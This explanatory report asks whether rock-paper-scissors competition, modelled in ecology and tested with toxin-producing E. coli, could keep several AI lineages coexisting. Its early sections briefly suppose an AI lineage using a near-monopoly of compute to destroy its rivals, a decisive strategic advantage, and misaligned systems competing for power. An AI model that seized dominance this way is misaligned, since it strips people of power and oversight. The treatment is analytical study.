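# Rock-paper-scissors competition and the coexistence of many AI systems

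## What a rock-paper-scissors contest is, and why it matters for AI

Rock-paper-scissors competition, or intransitive competition, is competition that contains a loop, in which A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A. In the hand game, paper beats rock, rock beats scissors, and scissors beats paper, so no hand beats both of the others. Biologists have found such loops among toxin-producing strains of gut bacteria and among the three male types of the side-blotched lizard, where they appear to help rival types coexist. Several companies build AI systems that compete for the same customers, money and computer chips. If these systems formed a loop, several of them might persist, contrary to a common expectation that a single system will end up with everything.

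Here, one competitor "displaces" another if, when only the two of them compete, it takes over the resources the other depends on. For AI systems, those resources are mainly computing power, users and revenue. Scoring higher on a test may help a system displace another, but it is not itself displacement.

### Terms

A *hierarchy* is a set of competitors that can be ranked so that each one beats all those below it. Three sprinters who reliably run the same race in 10, 11 and 12 seconds form a hierarchy. A *cycle* is a closed loop in which each competitor displaces the next and the last displaces the first. The shortest cycle has three members. Three competitors form three pairs, and each pair has two possible winners, so there are eight possible patterns of results. Six are hierarchies and two are cycles, one for each direction round the loop. A cycle among three rivals is therefore not extraordinary,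 but it shouldn't be assumed without evidence.

When a single number, such as speed or price, decides every contest, the competitors always form a hierarchy, because numbers have an order. A cycle needs at least two qualities that matter in different match-ups. For example, rock's hardness lets it beat scissors but doesn't help it against paper.

Each member of a cycle has a *counter*, the member that displaces it. Paper, for example, is the counter to rock. A *lineage* is a family of AI systems related by descent, which their owners copy, run and improve together. OpenAI's successive GPT models are one example. The biological equivalent is a strain of bacteria or a heritable type of lizard. *Coexistence* means that competition drives no competitor to extinction, even if their shares change. Two bakeries on one street coexist if trade swings between them for decades and neither closes.

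The last two terms, *multipolarity* and *singleton*, describe how power is distributed in the world. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a reference page on a forum about AI risk, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over. This report uses *multipolarity* slightly more strictly, to mean that several independent holders of AI power persist and none can overrule the rest. The great powers of eighteenth-century Europe were in roughly this position. A *singleton*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a single decision-maker at the highest level with no rival able to check it. Examples would be a world government with a monopoly of force or an AI system that had disarmed all its competitors. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft from a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, takes its name from the question of whether one superintelligence or several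 will shape the future.

### Competitive exclusion, and what a cycle changes

In the 1930s the biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of the single-celled animal *Paramecium* together, with fresh water every day and a constant flow of food. *P. caudatum* led at first, but *P. aurelia* recovered and drove it to extinction. Ecologists call this outcome competitive exclusion. When competitors form a hierarchy and share one limiting resource, the best one eventually displaces the rest, even if its advantage is slight. In a standard model, the winner is the species that can live on the lowest level of the resource. It reduces the supply until its rivals starve but it can still survive. The principle assumes constant conditions, and Gause could keep *P. caudatum* alive by changing the food and water. Natural communities often seem to violate the principle. Many species of plankton, for instance,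 live together in small regions of open sea on a few resources.

In a cycle, no competitor is best, so the rule that "the best one takes everything" does not apply. Even if all the members compete for the same resource, another can displace whichever one is winning.

Competitors can also escape exclusion without a cycle, for example by dividing the resources between them, and an observer could easily mistake the result for a cycle. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) gives a simple AI example, in which learning agents compete for rewards under different conditions, such as rising or volatile markets. Two agents that specialise in the same condition split its reward, while a lone specialist keeps the full reward for its condition, so the weaker of the two tends to move to another condition after repeated losses. The agents end up coexisting in separate niches with no cycle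 among them. The survival of several AI companies today is therefore weak evidence for a cycle, because they may have separate niches or exclusion may not have finished.

### Three things "stable" can mean

Someone who calls a world of many AI systems stable may mean that no lineage dies out, that the lineages' shares stay roughly constant, or that the world is safe for the people in it. Every lineage can survive even if the shares fluctuate or the world is unsafe for people.

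In a rock-paper-scissors contest, each type can survive indefinitely while its share of the population swings from almost everything to almost nothing. When nearly everyone plays rock, paper does well and spreads, which then allows scissors to spread. For bacteria, a near-monopoly is temporary, but an AI lineage with 90 percent of the world's computing power could use that position to end the contest permanently, for example by changing the rules or destroying the rival that would otherwise have displaced it.

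Even if many AI systems can survive alongside one another, humans may not be safe. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that an existential catastrophe could come from many misaligned systems of comparable capability, competing and coordinating in complicated ways. For Carlsmith, what matters is whether humans keep a share of the power. An equilibrium can also be bad for the players themselves. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as two players in a race. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium in the one-shot version of the game is mutual sabotage, where both players survive and neither has a reason to change course.

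*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a more detailed warning. (The coexistence in the title is between humans and AI, not among AI lineages.) In its model, an aligned AI system uses some of its resources to provide services to humans, which reduces its own replication. Natural selection can still favour alignment as a kind of insurance, because all the systems in a lineage may fail together, and humans may preferentially restore those that have helped them. But selection can favour less help than humans need to survive. AI lineages could therefore go on competing and doing people some good while the human population shrank.

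### The argument in five premises

An argument from cycles to lasting multipolarity needs all of the following:

1. AI lineages can displace one another.
2. The displacement relation among them contains a cycle.
3. The dynamics hold the cycle together, so that no member dies out as the shares move.
4. The cycle survives unequal improvement, when one lineage gets better faster than the others.
5. Coexisting lineages are separate holders of power.

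If any of these premises is false, the argument fails, although multipolarity might still arise in another way. Testing them also requires different kinds of evidence.

We can find out whether AI lineages can displace one another by looking at which models people adopt, drop and copy, and who gets the chips. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that choices by developers, consumers and regulators already influence which models end up in use, and compares these choices to the forces that determine whether an organism survives. Lo and Zhao take the comparison further, describing model lineages as replicating through deployment and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), varying through training, and competing for computing resources, capital and attention.

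Two works question how well natural selection describes AI development. *The Selfish Machine* replies to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. It argues that an evolutionary process becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more, and that AI development looks more like the domestication of animals. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether language models can reproduce and evolve by themselves, and found that very small ones can. A large model that copies its own weight file makes an exact copy, so selection has no variation to act on. Training a new model on the parent's samples takes substantial resources and passes on only part of the parent's knowledge. Hintze judges that lineages of large language models competing for compute and energy are "still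 far off".

These objections do not seem to apply to displacement in the sense that matters here. One breed of cattle can displace another because farmers prefer it, even though the cattle have no ambition. The objections do matter for the question of who does the displacing. If buyers and regulators do most of it, a cycle among AI lineages would partly reflect human preferences, and people could break or protect it through their choices.

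Showing that a cycle exists requires head-to-head results for every pairing of at least three lineages, with real resources at stake. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that one type of commercial AI agent might outcompete another, either because consumers prefer it or because it exploits the other's behaviour. That would be one of the three or more links a cycle needs. The paper presents the effect of competition on the types of agent that companies train and deploy as an open question for economists.

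Variety alone does not produce a cycle either. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models three strategies that people might follow: no AI, AI as a complement, and AI as a substitute. Both ways of using AI beat no AI in pairwise competition, and the substitute strategy can invade a population of complement users. The result is a hierarchy with substitution at the top. The strategies belong to human users, not AI lineages, so the model provides little direct evidence about premise 2, but it shows that three distinct ways of competing need not form a cycle. Although substitution wins the individual contest, populations that started with some complement users overtook those that started with substitute users in cumulative outcome after 18 generations.

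Mathematics can establish which cycles last and which tend towards extinction, and experiments on living populations can test whether the models match reality. Biology is most useful for this question of which cycles last, and much less useful for determining whether AI lineages form a cycle at all.

The relevant evidence on unequal improvement is the measured pace of progress on each quality that matters in the contest, together with models in which those qualities change over time. Writers on AI risk call the case in which Premise 4 fails a "decisive strategic advantage", which Bostrom defined as a lead sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives the term a narrower meaning, effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. In terms of cycles, a lineage with that advantage has no counter. Accepting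 Premise 4 therefore means betting that no lineage gains such an advantage, or at least that a new counter appears before the lineage can use it.

The last premise depends on ownership, control and bargaining, so performance data cannot settle it. Three lineages that belong to one company could displace one another for years without any multipolarity. The existing definitions also do not fit a cycle perfectly. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) requires AI systems with different goals, each with only partial power over the world, and stresses that none can destroy or control the others. In a cycle, every member can displace one of the others, but none can displace all of them. This is a weaker protection, and it may do little for a particular lineage or the people who rely on it.

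### Who has made the argument

We found no full statement of this argument for AI, or of the case against it, though one may well exist because the literature is scattered across preprints and blogs. The five premises above are our reconstruction, and none of the writers named here has endorsed them.

The closest thing to it is Beren Millidge's essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), which argues that a lasting balance among several AIs is more likely than a singleton. Millidge thinks the first advanced AI may be able to defeat any one rival, but probably not several at once. The rivals can see that a leader's advantages compound, so they form a coalition to contain it, as human players do in multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*. To win, the leader would have to turn its head start into dominance before the others catch up. Millidge doubts that this would be easy in a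 close race, partly because training a successor model seems to take three to six months, which leaves time for only a few rounds of self-improvement.

Unlike a cycle, a coalition can work in a plain hierarchy, with the weaker AIs acting together to hold back the strongest. In a cycle, the AI that counters the leader needs no allies. A coalition breaks down if its members cannot trust one another or if the leader outgrows their combined strength, while a cycle breaks down if the leader repairs the one weakness that its counter exploits. Millidge calls the essay highly speculative and grants that a multipolar world is potentially more dangerous than a singleton. He also raises the possibility that rival AIs would strike a deal and divide resources according to their power, in which case it is not obvious that they would remain separate holders of power for long.

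Other arguments for a future with many AI systems rest on different grounds. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* proposes extending civilisation's habits of voluntary cooperation to new AIs. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) disputes the assumption that one company with centralised decision-making will develop artificial general intelligence. Its claim concerns the origin of such systems and leaves open whether they would keep coexisting.

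By contrast, *Godlike Causal Eventuality* describes a simulation in which one agent achieved complete dominance in every trial, regardless of the amount of random noise. Noise affected only which agent won. At a high noise setting, an agent that started with a 10 percent advantage in capability won 47 percent of the time, about the same as chance. The simulation is a useful model of exclusion, but it has only two agents competing for a lead in capability, and a cycle requires at least three.

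## Mathematical models of cyclic competition

Cyclic competition does not guarantee coexistence. "A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A" describes three separate contests, each between two competitors. When all three compete at once, their shares may settle at constant values or oscillate indefinitely, or one competitor may disappear and then a second. The outcome depends mainly on how fast a rare competitor recovers compared with how fast a losing one declines. The third of the five premises, that the dynamics preserve the cycle, therefore needs its own argument.

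### Gains and losses

Biologists often model such contests with the *replicator equation*, in which a type's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Let a, b and c be the shares of A, B and C, which add up to 1. Individuals meet at random. When two different types meet, the winner gains w and the loser loses l. When two of the same type meet, nothing changes. A wins against B and loses to C, so its average payoff is wb − lc. Every meeting between different types adds w to the population's total and takes away l, so the population average is (w − l)(ab + bc + ca). The equation for A is therefore

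da/dt = a [wb − lc − (w − l)(ab + bc + ca)]

The equations for B and C have the same form, with each letter moved one place round the loop.

Suppose w and l both equal 1, and A holds 60 percent of the population, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. Relative to its size, A's share grows at a rate of 0.2, while C's grows at 0.3 and B's shrinks at 0.5. C, the rarest type, grows fastest because it beats A, the most common type.

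The shares can stand still with all three types present only at one third each. A simple test of whether the population moves towards that point is the product abc, which is largest (1/27) when the shares are equal and zero when a type is missing. The replicator equation implies that this product grows at the proportional rate (w − l)(1 − 3(ab + bc + ca)). The second factor is zero at equal shares and positive everywhere else, so only the sign of w − l matters:

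- If w is greater than l, the product rises and the population spirals inward to equal shares.
- If w equals l, the product never changes. The population follows a closed orbit and keeps returning to where it started.
- If w is less than l, the product falls towards zero and the population spirals outward in ever wider swings.

When almost everyone is A, the few C individuals meet A nearly every time and win, so C grows at rate w. The few B individuals also meet A nearly every time but lose, so B declines at rate l. If w is larger than l, types recover from rarity faster than they became rare.

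The gains and losses can differ between types. *Spatial heterogeneity promotes coexistence of rock-paper-scissor metacommunities* (Schreiber and Killingback, 2012) gives the general rule that all three types persist if the product of the three gains exceeds the product of the three losses. One large gain can therefore make up for two small ones. For example, if one winner gains 4, the other two gain 1 each, and every loser loses 1.5, all three types persist because 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 exceeds 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375.

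### The May-Leonard model

The replicator equation follows only shares. In 1975 Robert May and Warren Leonard published a model in which total numbers can change too. With a, b and c now standing for population densities, their equations are

da/dt = a (1 − a − βb − αc)

db/dt = b (1 − b − βc − αa)

dc/dt = c (1 − c − βa − αb)

Each competitor would grow to a density of 1 alone. The coefficient α measures the harm a competitor suffers from its counter, and β measures the harm it suffers from its victim. In a cycle, α is above 1 and β is below 1, so a competitor suffers more harm from its counter, and less from its victim, than from its own kind.

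Near a monopoly of A, where a is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, C grows at the rate 1 − β and B declines at the rate α − 1, which correspond to w and l. C grows faster than B declines when α + β is below 2.

*Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics* (Sorin, Zaks and Nepomnyashchy, 2026) describes how the outcome of competition depends on α + β. When the sum is below 2, the three competitors settle at a density of 1/(1 + α + β) each. When it is exactly 2, they follow closed orbits. With α = 2 and β = 0, a small orbit around the equilibrium takes about 10.9 units of time, and the period grows without limit for orbits that pass closer to extinction. When the sum is above 2, the equilibrium is unstable and the population approaches a *heteroclinic cycle*, a path that passes close to one near-monopoly after another and stays longer at each. A's near-monopoly gives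 way to C's, C's to B's, and B's to A's, because each competitor loses to the next.

Each stay near a monopoly is longer than the last by a factor of about (α − 1)/(1 − β). Suppose the population arrives near a monopoly of A when C has a tiny density ε. C grows at the rate 1 − β, so it takes about ln(1/ε)/(1 − β) to become common and end the monopoly. Meanwhile B, which was common at the start, declines at the rate α − 1 to a density of about ε raised to the power (α − 1)/(1 − β). C's monopoly comes next and lasts until B becomes common again, which takes longer by the same factor because B starts from this lower density. The moves between monopolies take a roughly fixed time, which soon becomes negligible.

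Take α = 1.8 and β = 0.6. Rare competitors then recover at a rate of 0.4 and losing ones decline at 0.8, so each stay is twice as long as the last. If C starts at a density of one in a thousand, the first three stays look like this:

| Near-monopoly of | Its counter starts at | Length of stay | The third competitor falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C: 10⁻³ | 17 | B: 10⁻⁶ |
| C | B: 10⁻⁶ | 35 | A: 10⁻¹² |
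| B | A: 10⁻¹² | 69 | C: 10⁻²⁴ |

In the equations, a species can recover from a density of 10⁻²⁴, because any positive number can grow back. But real populations consist of whole individuals. In a population of a million, B is down to about one individual by the end of the first stay, and a single accident can make it extinct. In a population of a million million, B faces the same danger in the second stay. With these coefficients, squaring the population size delays the danger by only one stay.

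Once one member dies out, a second soon follows. If A disappears, B no longer has a counter and displaces C. The survivor is the member whose counter died out first.

Some changes to the model stop the stays from lengthening. Sorin and colleagues set β to 0 and halved one competitor's growth rate, which in their equations also halves the density it reaches alone. The three then coexist at constant densities up to α = 2.24, compared with 2 for equal competitors. Between 2.24 and 2.38 they follow a *limit cycle*, a regular oscillation of fixed size, and above 2.38 the population approaches the heteroclinic cycle. Slower growth in one competitor makes coexistence more robust here, provided that this competitor can still displace the one it beats.

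A small flow of newcomers can also help competing types coexist. *Chaos in Coupled Heteroclinic Cycles and its Piecewise-Constant Representation* (Pikovsky and Nepomnyashchy, 2022) models two populations whose cycles run in opposite directions, with a small fraction of each type passing between them. Any exchange, however slight, eliminates the heteroclinic cycle because arrivals keep replenishing the rare types. Weak exchange mostly produces chaotic fluctuations, while stronger exchange produces regular oscillations. However, one of the exchange rates in the paper is about 6 in 10¹⁶. At that rate, a rare type in a finite population could die out long before a newcomer arrived.

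### Unequal kill rates

Members of a cycle may also differ in how fast they displace their victims. Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues (2008), in *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species*, use a model with a fixed number of individuals, in which a killer replaces its victim with a copy of itself. A kills B at rate kA, B kills C at rate kB, and C kills A at rate kC. The shares then change as follows:

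da/dt = a (kA b − kC c)

db/dt = b (kB c − kA a)

dc/dt = c (kC a − kB b)

A share stands still when its gains equal its losses. For A this requires kA b = kC c, for B it requires kB c = kA a, and for C it requires kC a = kB b. All three hold together when

a : b : c = kB : kC : kA

Each member's equilibrium share is proportional to the kill rate of the member it beats. For example, C beats A, so C's share is proportional to A's kill rate.

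If the three rates are equal, each member has a one-third share. If kA doubles, A and B have a quarter each and C has half. A has become twice as good at killing, but its share has fallen, while C has gained without changing. B keeps C in check, so when A kills more of B, C multiplies and kills more of A.

Better defence has a different effect. If A halves the rate at which C kills it, the shares become 2/5 for A, 1/5 for B and 2/5 for C. A and C gain equally because B is now rarer. Both calculations change only one link in the loop, so they don't apply to an advantage against all rivals at once.

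### Survival of the weakest

Frean and Abraham (2001), in *Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest*, found that the least competitive of three species in a loop should have the largest population, and that it is the least likely to die out when a finite population oscillates. The equations above only partly support the claim about population size. If A has the lowest kill rate, C is always the rarest species, but A is the most numerous only if B's kill rate is higher than C's.

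The claim about survival has stronger support. In Berr and colleagues' model, the equilibrium is neutral, as in the replicator equation when w equals l. Without chance events, the population would stay on one closed orbit forever. Random kills move it between orbits until two types have disappeared. The time this takes is roughly proportional to the number of individuals, N. Berr and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each set of rates. In large populations the slowest killer usually survived, and its probability of surviving approaches 1 as N grows.

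When A displaces B more slowly than B displaces C or C displaces A, C has the smallest equilibrium share and comes closest to extinction in each cycle. Suppose the rates are 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B and C, in a population of 10,000. On the orbit where C falls to a single individual at its lowest point, A and B never fall below about 65. C is therefore by far the most likely to die out first. If it does, only A and B remain, and A eventually displaces B despite its lower rate.

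A different rule applies in very small populations. With one individual of each type, the first kill settles the outcome. If B kills C, nothing is left that can kill A, and A goes on to displace B. A's chance of survival is therefore B's share of the total kill rate, and the type with the best chance is the one that takes part in the fewest fights. Berr and colleagues call this the "law of stay-out". It describes populations of up to about 20, while survival of the weakest applies above about 100. According to *Survival behavior in the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (2017), the outcome is typically close to certain only above about 10,000.

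Local contests can also change the winner. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* (Liao, Miano and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory test in which the weakest of three bacterial strains usually won. The researchers also modelled the contest on a grid. When the middle strain's toxin was nearly as weak as the weakest strain's, the middle strain was the most likely winner. When that toxin was somewhat stronger, all three strains could coexist. The strongest strain won only when it started inside two rings formed by the others, where the middle strain shielded it from the strain that beats it.

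Even where weakness is an advantage, a species may not stay weak. Frean and Abraham point out that evolution favours the most competitive individuals within each species, although their success reduces the species' population. They compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource by each taking what suits them best. In cyclic competition, however, the effect helps to maintain diversity, presumably because it reduces the weakest species' advantage. An AI lineage with a single owner differs from a species. If the owner understood the cycle well enough and could afford to lose sales in the meantime, it could hold back an attack that would strengthen the competitor that beats its lineage.

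### Space and movement

All the equations so far assume that any individual can meet any other. *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2007) instead places individuals on a square grid, where they interact only with their four nearest neighbours. Each site is empty or holds one individual. An individual can kill a neighbour of the type it beats, which leaves that site empty, or reproduce into an empty neighbouring site. It can also move by swapping places with a neighbour or entering an empty neighbouring site. Without the grid, these rules give the unstable version of the May-Leonard model, so a well-mixed population would lose two of its three types.

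On the grid, the outcome depends on mobility, which Reichenbach and colleagues measure as the fraction of the grid that an individual typically explores in one unit of time. When killing and reproduction occur at equal rates, all three types survive if mobility is below a threshold of about (4.5 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁴. They form rotating spirals, in which each type advances into the one it beats, followed by the one that beats it. Above the threshold, one type, determined by chance, takes over the grid. The transition becomes sharper as the grid grows.

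Slow movement protects the cycle because different regions are at different stages of it, with A dominating one while B or C dominates another. A type that vanishes locally can then return from a neighboring region. Faster movement makes the spirals wider. In one pair of simulations, a tenfold increase in mobility widened them from 0.21 to 0.65 of the grid's side length. At about 0.8 of the side length, a spiral no longer fits, so the whole grid goes through the same stage at once and behaves like a well-mixed population.

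The mobility threshold is within the range of mobilities found in real organisms. Reichenbach and colleagues put the threshold at about 500 square micrometres per second for *E. coli* on a dish about 10 centimetres wide, and bacteria swimming in very soft agar can explore more than 1,000 square micrometres per second. Mansfield (2006), in *Stability and evolution in rock-paper-scissors ecologies*, similarly found that three species coexist stably on a grid only when their offspring disperse over a short enough distance.

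Permanent differences between places can also keep a cycle going. Schreiber and Killingback simulated 30 habitat patches. The stakes were nearly twice as high in some patches as in others, but in every patch a winner gained only 85 percent of what a loser lost, so the cycle would have failed in any patch alone. All three types persisted when 0.5 percent of offspring dispersed, but when half dispersed, the swings grew towards extinction. With little movement, a type can recover where its gains are largest and hold on where its losses are smallest, whereas heavy movement averages out these differences.

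### More than three competitors

With more competitors, the pattern of wins forms a *tournament*, a network in which an arrow joins every pair and points to the winner. *A competitive network theory of species diversity* (Allesina and Levine, 2011) uses game theory to calculate every species' equilibrium share from the network alone. In the simplest tournaments, where every win counts the same, only an odd number of species can persist together.

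To see why, suppose each contest scores +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. All the species can hold constant shares only if each has an average score of zero. This gives one equation per species, and the equations have a solution with any species present only if the determinant of the table of scores, a single number calculated from its entries, is zero. Swapping the table's rows and columns leaves the determinant unchanged. But the swap also reverses every sign, since A's +1 against B is B's −1 against A, and this multiplies the determinant by −1 once for each species. With an odd number of species, the determinant equals its own negative, so it must be zero. With an even number, it is always an odd whole number, so it can't be zero and at least one species must go extinct.

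Suppose four species form a loop in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. Suppose also that A beats C and B beats D. Then A, B and D form a rock-paper-scissors loop, and C dies out because it beats only one of those three. An odd number of species doesn't guarantee coexistence either, since only one of three species in a hierarchy survives. But five species can all persist if each beats two of the others and loses to two.

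If a coin toss decided each contest, a group of four competitors would end up with a single survivor half the time, less often than a group of three. Real contests are not decided at random, but Allesina and Levine find that when several factors limit the species, the most likely outcome is that many of them coexist.

The +1 and −1 scores make this the neutral case again, so despite the equilibrium, chance will eventually remove members in a finite population. Allesina and Levine explain in UC Santa Barbara's *Rock-Paper-Scissors Tournaments Explain Ecological Diversity* that a rare species may be the one that closes the loop, and its loss can set off a cascade of extinctions. Ecologists also disagree about whether loops make large communities more stable. *Competitive hierarchies in bryozoan assemblages mitigate network instability* argues instead that hierarchies reduce instability by keeping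 feedback loops weak.

The odd-number rule assumes that every pair competes. Suppose instead that in a ring of four, A and C do not compete with each other, and neither do B and D. The rate equations then predict that the pair with the larger product of kill rates survives. If kA × kC is greater than kB × kD, B and D die out, and A and C coexist because neither kills the other.

Survival of the weakest does not hold in a ring of four species. *Stochastic evolution of four species in cyclic competition* (2012) proposes a more general rule, that "the prey of the prey of the weakest" is the least likely to survive. With three species, that is the weakest one's predator, so the rule reduces to survival of the weakest. With four, the rule is less reliable when the product of A's and C's kill rates is close to the product of B's and D's, and even a pair with a clearly higher product can die out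 by chance. With kill rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.9 and 1 for A to D, the products are 0.09 and 0.25, which favours B and D, but that pair died out in 3 percent of the simulations.

### When a cycle protects its members

Simulations by Gallien and co-authors (2017) found that cyclic competition can either stabilise or destabilise coexistence. In the three-member models, a cycle maintains coexistence if rare types recover faster than losing types decline. Reichenbach and colleagues note that the expected time to extinction then typically grows exponentially with the number of individuals, so a large population can keep all its types for an extremely long time. If the two rates are equal, the time grows only in proportion to the number of individuals. If decline is faster, the time grows roughly with the logarithm of that number, and coexistence requires other conditions, such as local contests or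 a sufficient flow of newcomers.

Coexistence also requires that the loop stay closed and that its rates not drift too far. Sorin and colleagues alternated the coefficients between two seasons. This could turn a regular oscillation into a heteroclinic cycle or chaos, but it also allowed forms of coexistence that were impossible under constant conditions.

For AI lineages, the comparison would be between how fast a nearly abandoned lineage wins back users and computing power from a dominant one and how fast an outcompeted lineage loses them. Companies can sell the same model almost everywhere at once, which resembles high mobility, so distance does not protect lineages from competitors, though national rules or separate markets could. But a company can store the weights of a failed model and relaunch it later, so a lineage could return even after its share had fallen to zero, provided its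 owner still had the money and chips to run it.

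## Experiments with toxin-producing bacteria

In the models, competitors in an unstable cycle can coexist if they meet only their neighbours, but the cycle loses members if they mix freely. Bacteria are well suited to testing this because they can go through about ten generations in a day, and some strains of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, form a cycle based on a toxin. The experiments mostly concern the third premise, that the dynamics hold a cycle together. Every member survived in some experiments, but in others much the same cycle lost a member within a day or two because the bacteria were stirred or the starting mix of strains was different.

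### Colicins and the order of costs

Some strains of *E. coli* make *colicins*, proteins that kill other *E. coli* and close relatives. Some colicins cut up the victim's DNA, while others stop the victim from making proteins or open holes in its membrane. A producer usually carries the genes for its colicin on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA separate from the chromosome. One gene codes for the toxin, another makes the cell immune to it, and a third makes the cell burst. Majeed, Lampert and colleagues (2013) explain in *The Weak Shall Inherit* that producers cannot secrete the toxin, so a cell must die to release it. Only a small proportion of the cells do this at any time, and the survivors benefit.

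A resistant strain has a mutation in one of the surface proteins that colicin uses to enter the cell. The same protein also helps the cell take in nutrients, so resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones. But they don't carry the plasmid or burst to release toxin, so they can still grow faster than producers. This gives a cycle:

- The producer displaces the sensitive strain by killing it.
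- The sensitive strain displaces the resistant strain by outgrowing it.
- The resistant strain displaces the producer by outgrowing it.

Toxin determines the outcome of only one of these contests. The other two depend on growth rate, which must be highest in the sensitive strain and lowest in the producer for the cycle to hold. If resistance did not slow growth, the sensitive strain could no longer displace the resistant one, and the cycle would break. If resistance slowed growth more than making toxin does, the producer would outgrow the resistant strain as well as kill the sensitive one, so it would beat both.

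Benjamin Kerr and colleagues measured these differences for an experiment published in 2002. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities by Bäcker, Doekes and colleagues (2026), uses the experiment as a well-studied example. Kerr's team grew pairs of strains together for 24 hours and compared how many times each strain had doubled. In liquid, the resistant strain doubled 0.59 times as often as the sensitive strain and 1.91 times as often as the producer. On agar, a jelly that bacteria grow on, the figures were 0.73 and 1.90. If the resistant and sensitive strains start at equal numbers and the sensitive one doubles ten times in a day, a ratio of 0.59 leaves it about 17 times as numerous as the resistant one. For the producer and the sensitive strain, the team checked only that the producer's colicin killed sensitive cells.

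According to Majeed and colleagues, producers in a well-mixed liquid beat the sensitive strain only if they start above a certain share of the population, a condition that the simplest models leave out. When producers are rare, some die releasing the toxin, while every cell in the liquid can use the food that dead cells leave behind. On a surface, that food is mostly next to the producers, so they can spread even when they are rare. In a flask, therefore, the producer may displace the sensitive strain when it is common but be unable to recover once it is rare, and a lasting cycle requires that recovery.

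### Undisturbed plates, shaken flasks and mixed plates

Kerr's team grew all three strains together on undisturbed plates, on mixed plates and in shaken flasks of liquid. The undisturbed plates started with single-strain droplets in a hexagonal pattern on agar. Every 24 hours the researchers pressed each plate onto sterile velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which transferred a sample of the bacteria and kept their positions. The mixed plates differed only in that the researchers pressed each one onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern. For the flasks, they moved a small sample into fresh liquid every day. Each treatment ran for one week, or about 66 generations, with three replicates.

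| Treatment | Contact between strains | Strains still detectable after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed plate | Mostly with neighbours | Producer, sensitive and resistant |
| Shaken flask | With the whole population | Resistant |
| Mixed plate | Reshuffled every day | Resistant |

The mixed and undisturbed plates had the same surface and food, but all three strains survived only on the undisturbed plate. The results therefore can't be explained just by bacteria behaving differently on agar and in liquid.

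In the flask, the sensitive strain disappeared within about a day and the producer within about five. Stirring kept exposing the sensitive cells to the toxin. Once the sensitive cells were gone, the resistant strain had no counter, and it outgrew the producer. This matches the models, in which the survivor is the member whose counter died out first.

On the undisturbed plates, the strains formed patches that chased one another. Photographs show producers advancing into sensitive patches and resistant cells advancing into producer patches. They could not show sensitive cells advancing into resistant patches, because those two strains grew to similar densities. The team inferred this advance because the sensitive strain did not steadily decline, despite its losses to the producer. Each strain soon lost the ground it gained to the strain that displaces it, so none could take over the plate.

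The team stopped after only a week because many new resistant mutants had by then arisen from the sensitive strain, so the competitors were no longer the ones the experiment had started with. The evidence for longer periods comes from a simulation on a grid of 250 by 250 sites. When cells interacted only with their eight nearest neighbours, all three strains could persist for at least 10,000 turnovers of the grid across a substantial range of growth and killing rates. When every cell could interact with every other, all three strains never persisted that long within the range the team mapped.

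Bacteria in nature usually live in conditions more like those on the undisturbed plate. Bäcker and colleagues report that most microbial interactions extend over only a few cell lengths, even when a diffusing chemical carries them, because nearby cells absorb the chemical first. In soil, the estimated range is about 20 micrometres.

Some bacterial cycles do not need local contact. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* secretes pyoverdine, a molecule that collects iron. *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation* describes experiments by Inglis and colleagues with a pyoverdine producer, a "cheater" that uses the producer's pyoverdine without making any, and a "loner" that makes its own iron-collecting molecule. The producer outcompetes the loner, the loner outcompetes the cheater, and the cheater outcompetes the producer. Inglis and colleagues observed rock-paper-scissors dynamics among the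 three in well-mixed cultures. Mixing ended the colicin cycle because of how that cycle's gains and losses balanced, and a different mechanism can balance them differently.

### The cycle in living mice

In 2004 Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley of Yale University looked for the cycle in the guts of mice. They gave 72 mice an antibiotic that removed the existing *E. coli* and similar bacteria, then introduced laboratory strains that could survive it. They used colicin E1, which makes holes in membranes, in half the mice and colicin E2, which cuts DNA, in the other half. Each cage held three mice, one given the producer strain, one the sensitive strain and one the resistant strain. Bacteria could pass from mouse to mouse, and the researchers tracked the strains by sampling the droppings.

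With colicin E1, the dominant strain changed roughly a hundred or more times over 12 weeks. All three displacements occurred more often than their reverses, and a statistical test supported each one at the 95 percent level. With colicin E2, the data showed support for the producer displacing the sensitive strain and the resistant strain displacing the producer, but sensitive strains died out too early to test whether they displace resistant ones. Kirkup and Riley therefore put a new mouse carrying the sensitive strain into cages where the resistant strain had taken over. The sensitive strain displaced the resistant one in 11 of 16 mice, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

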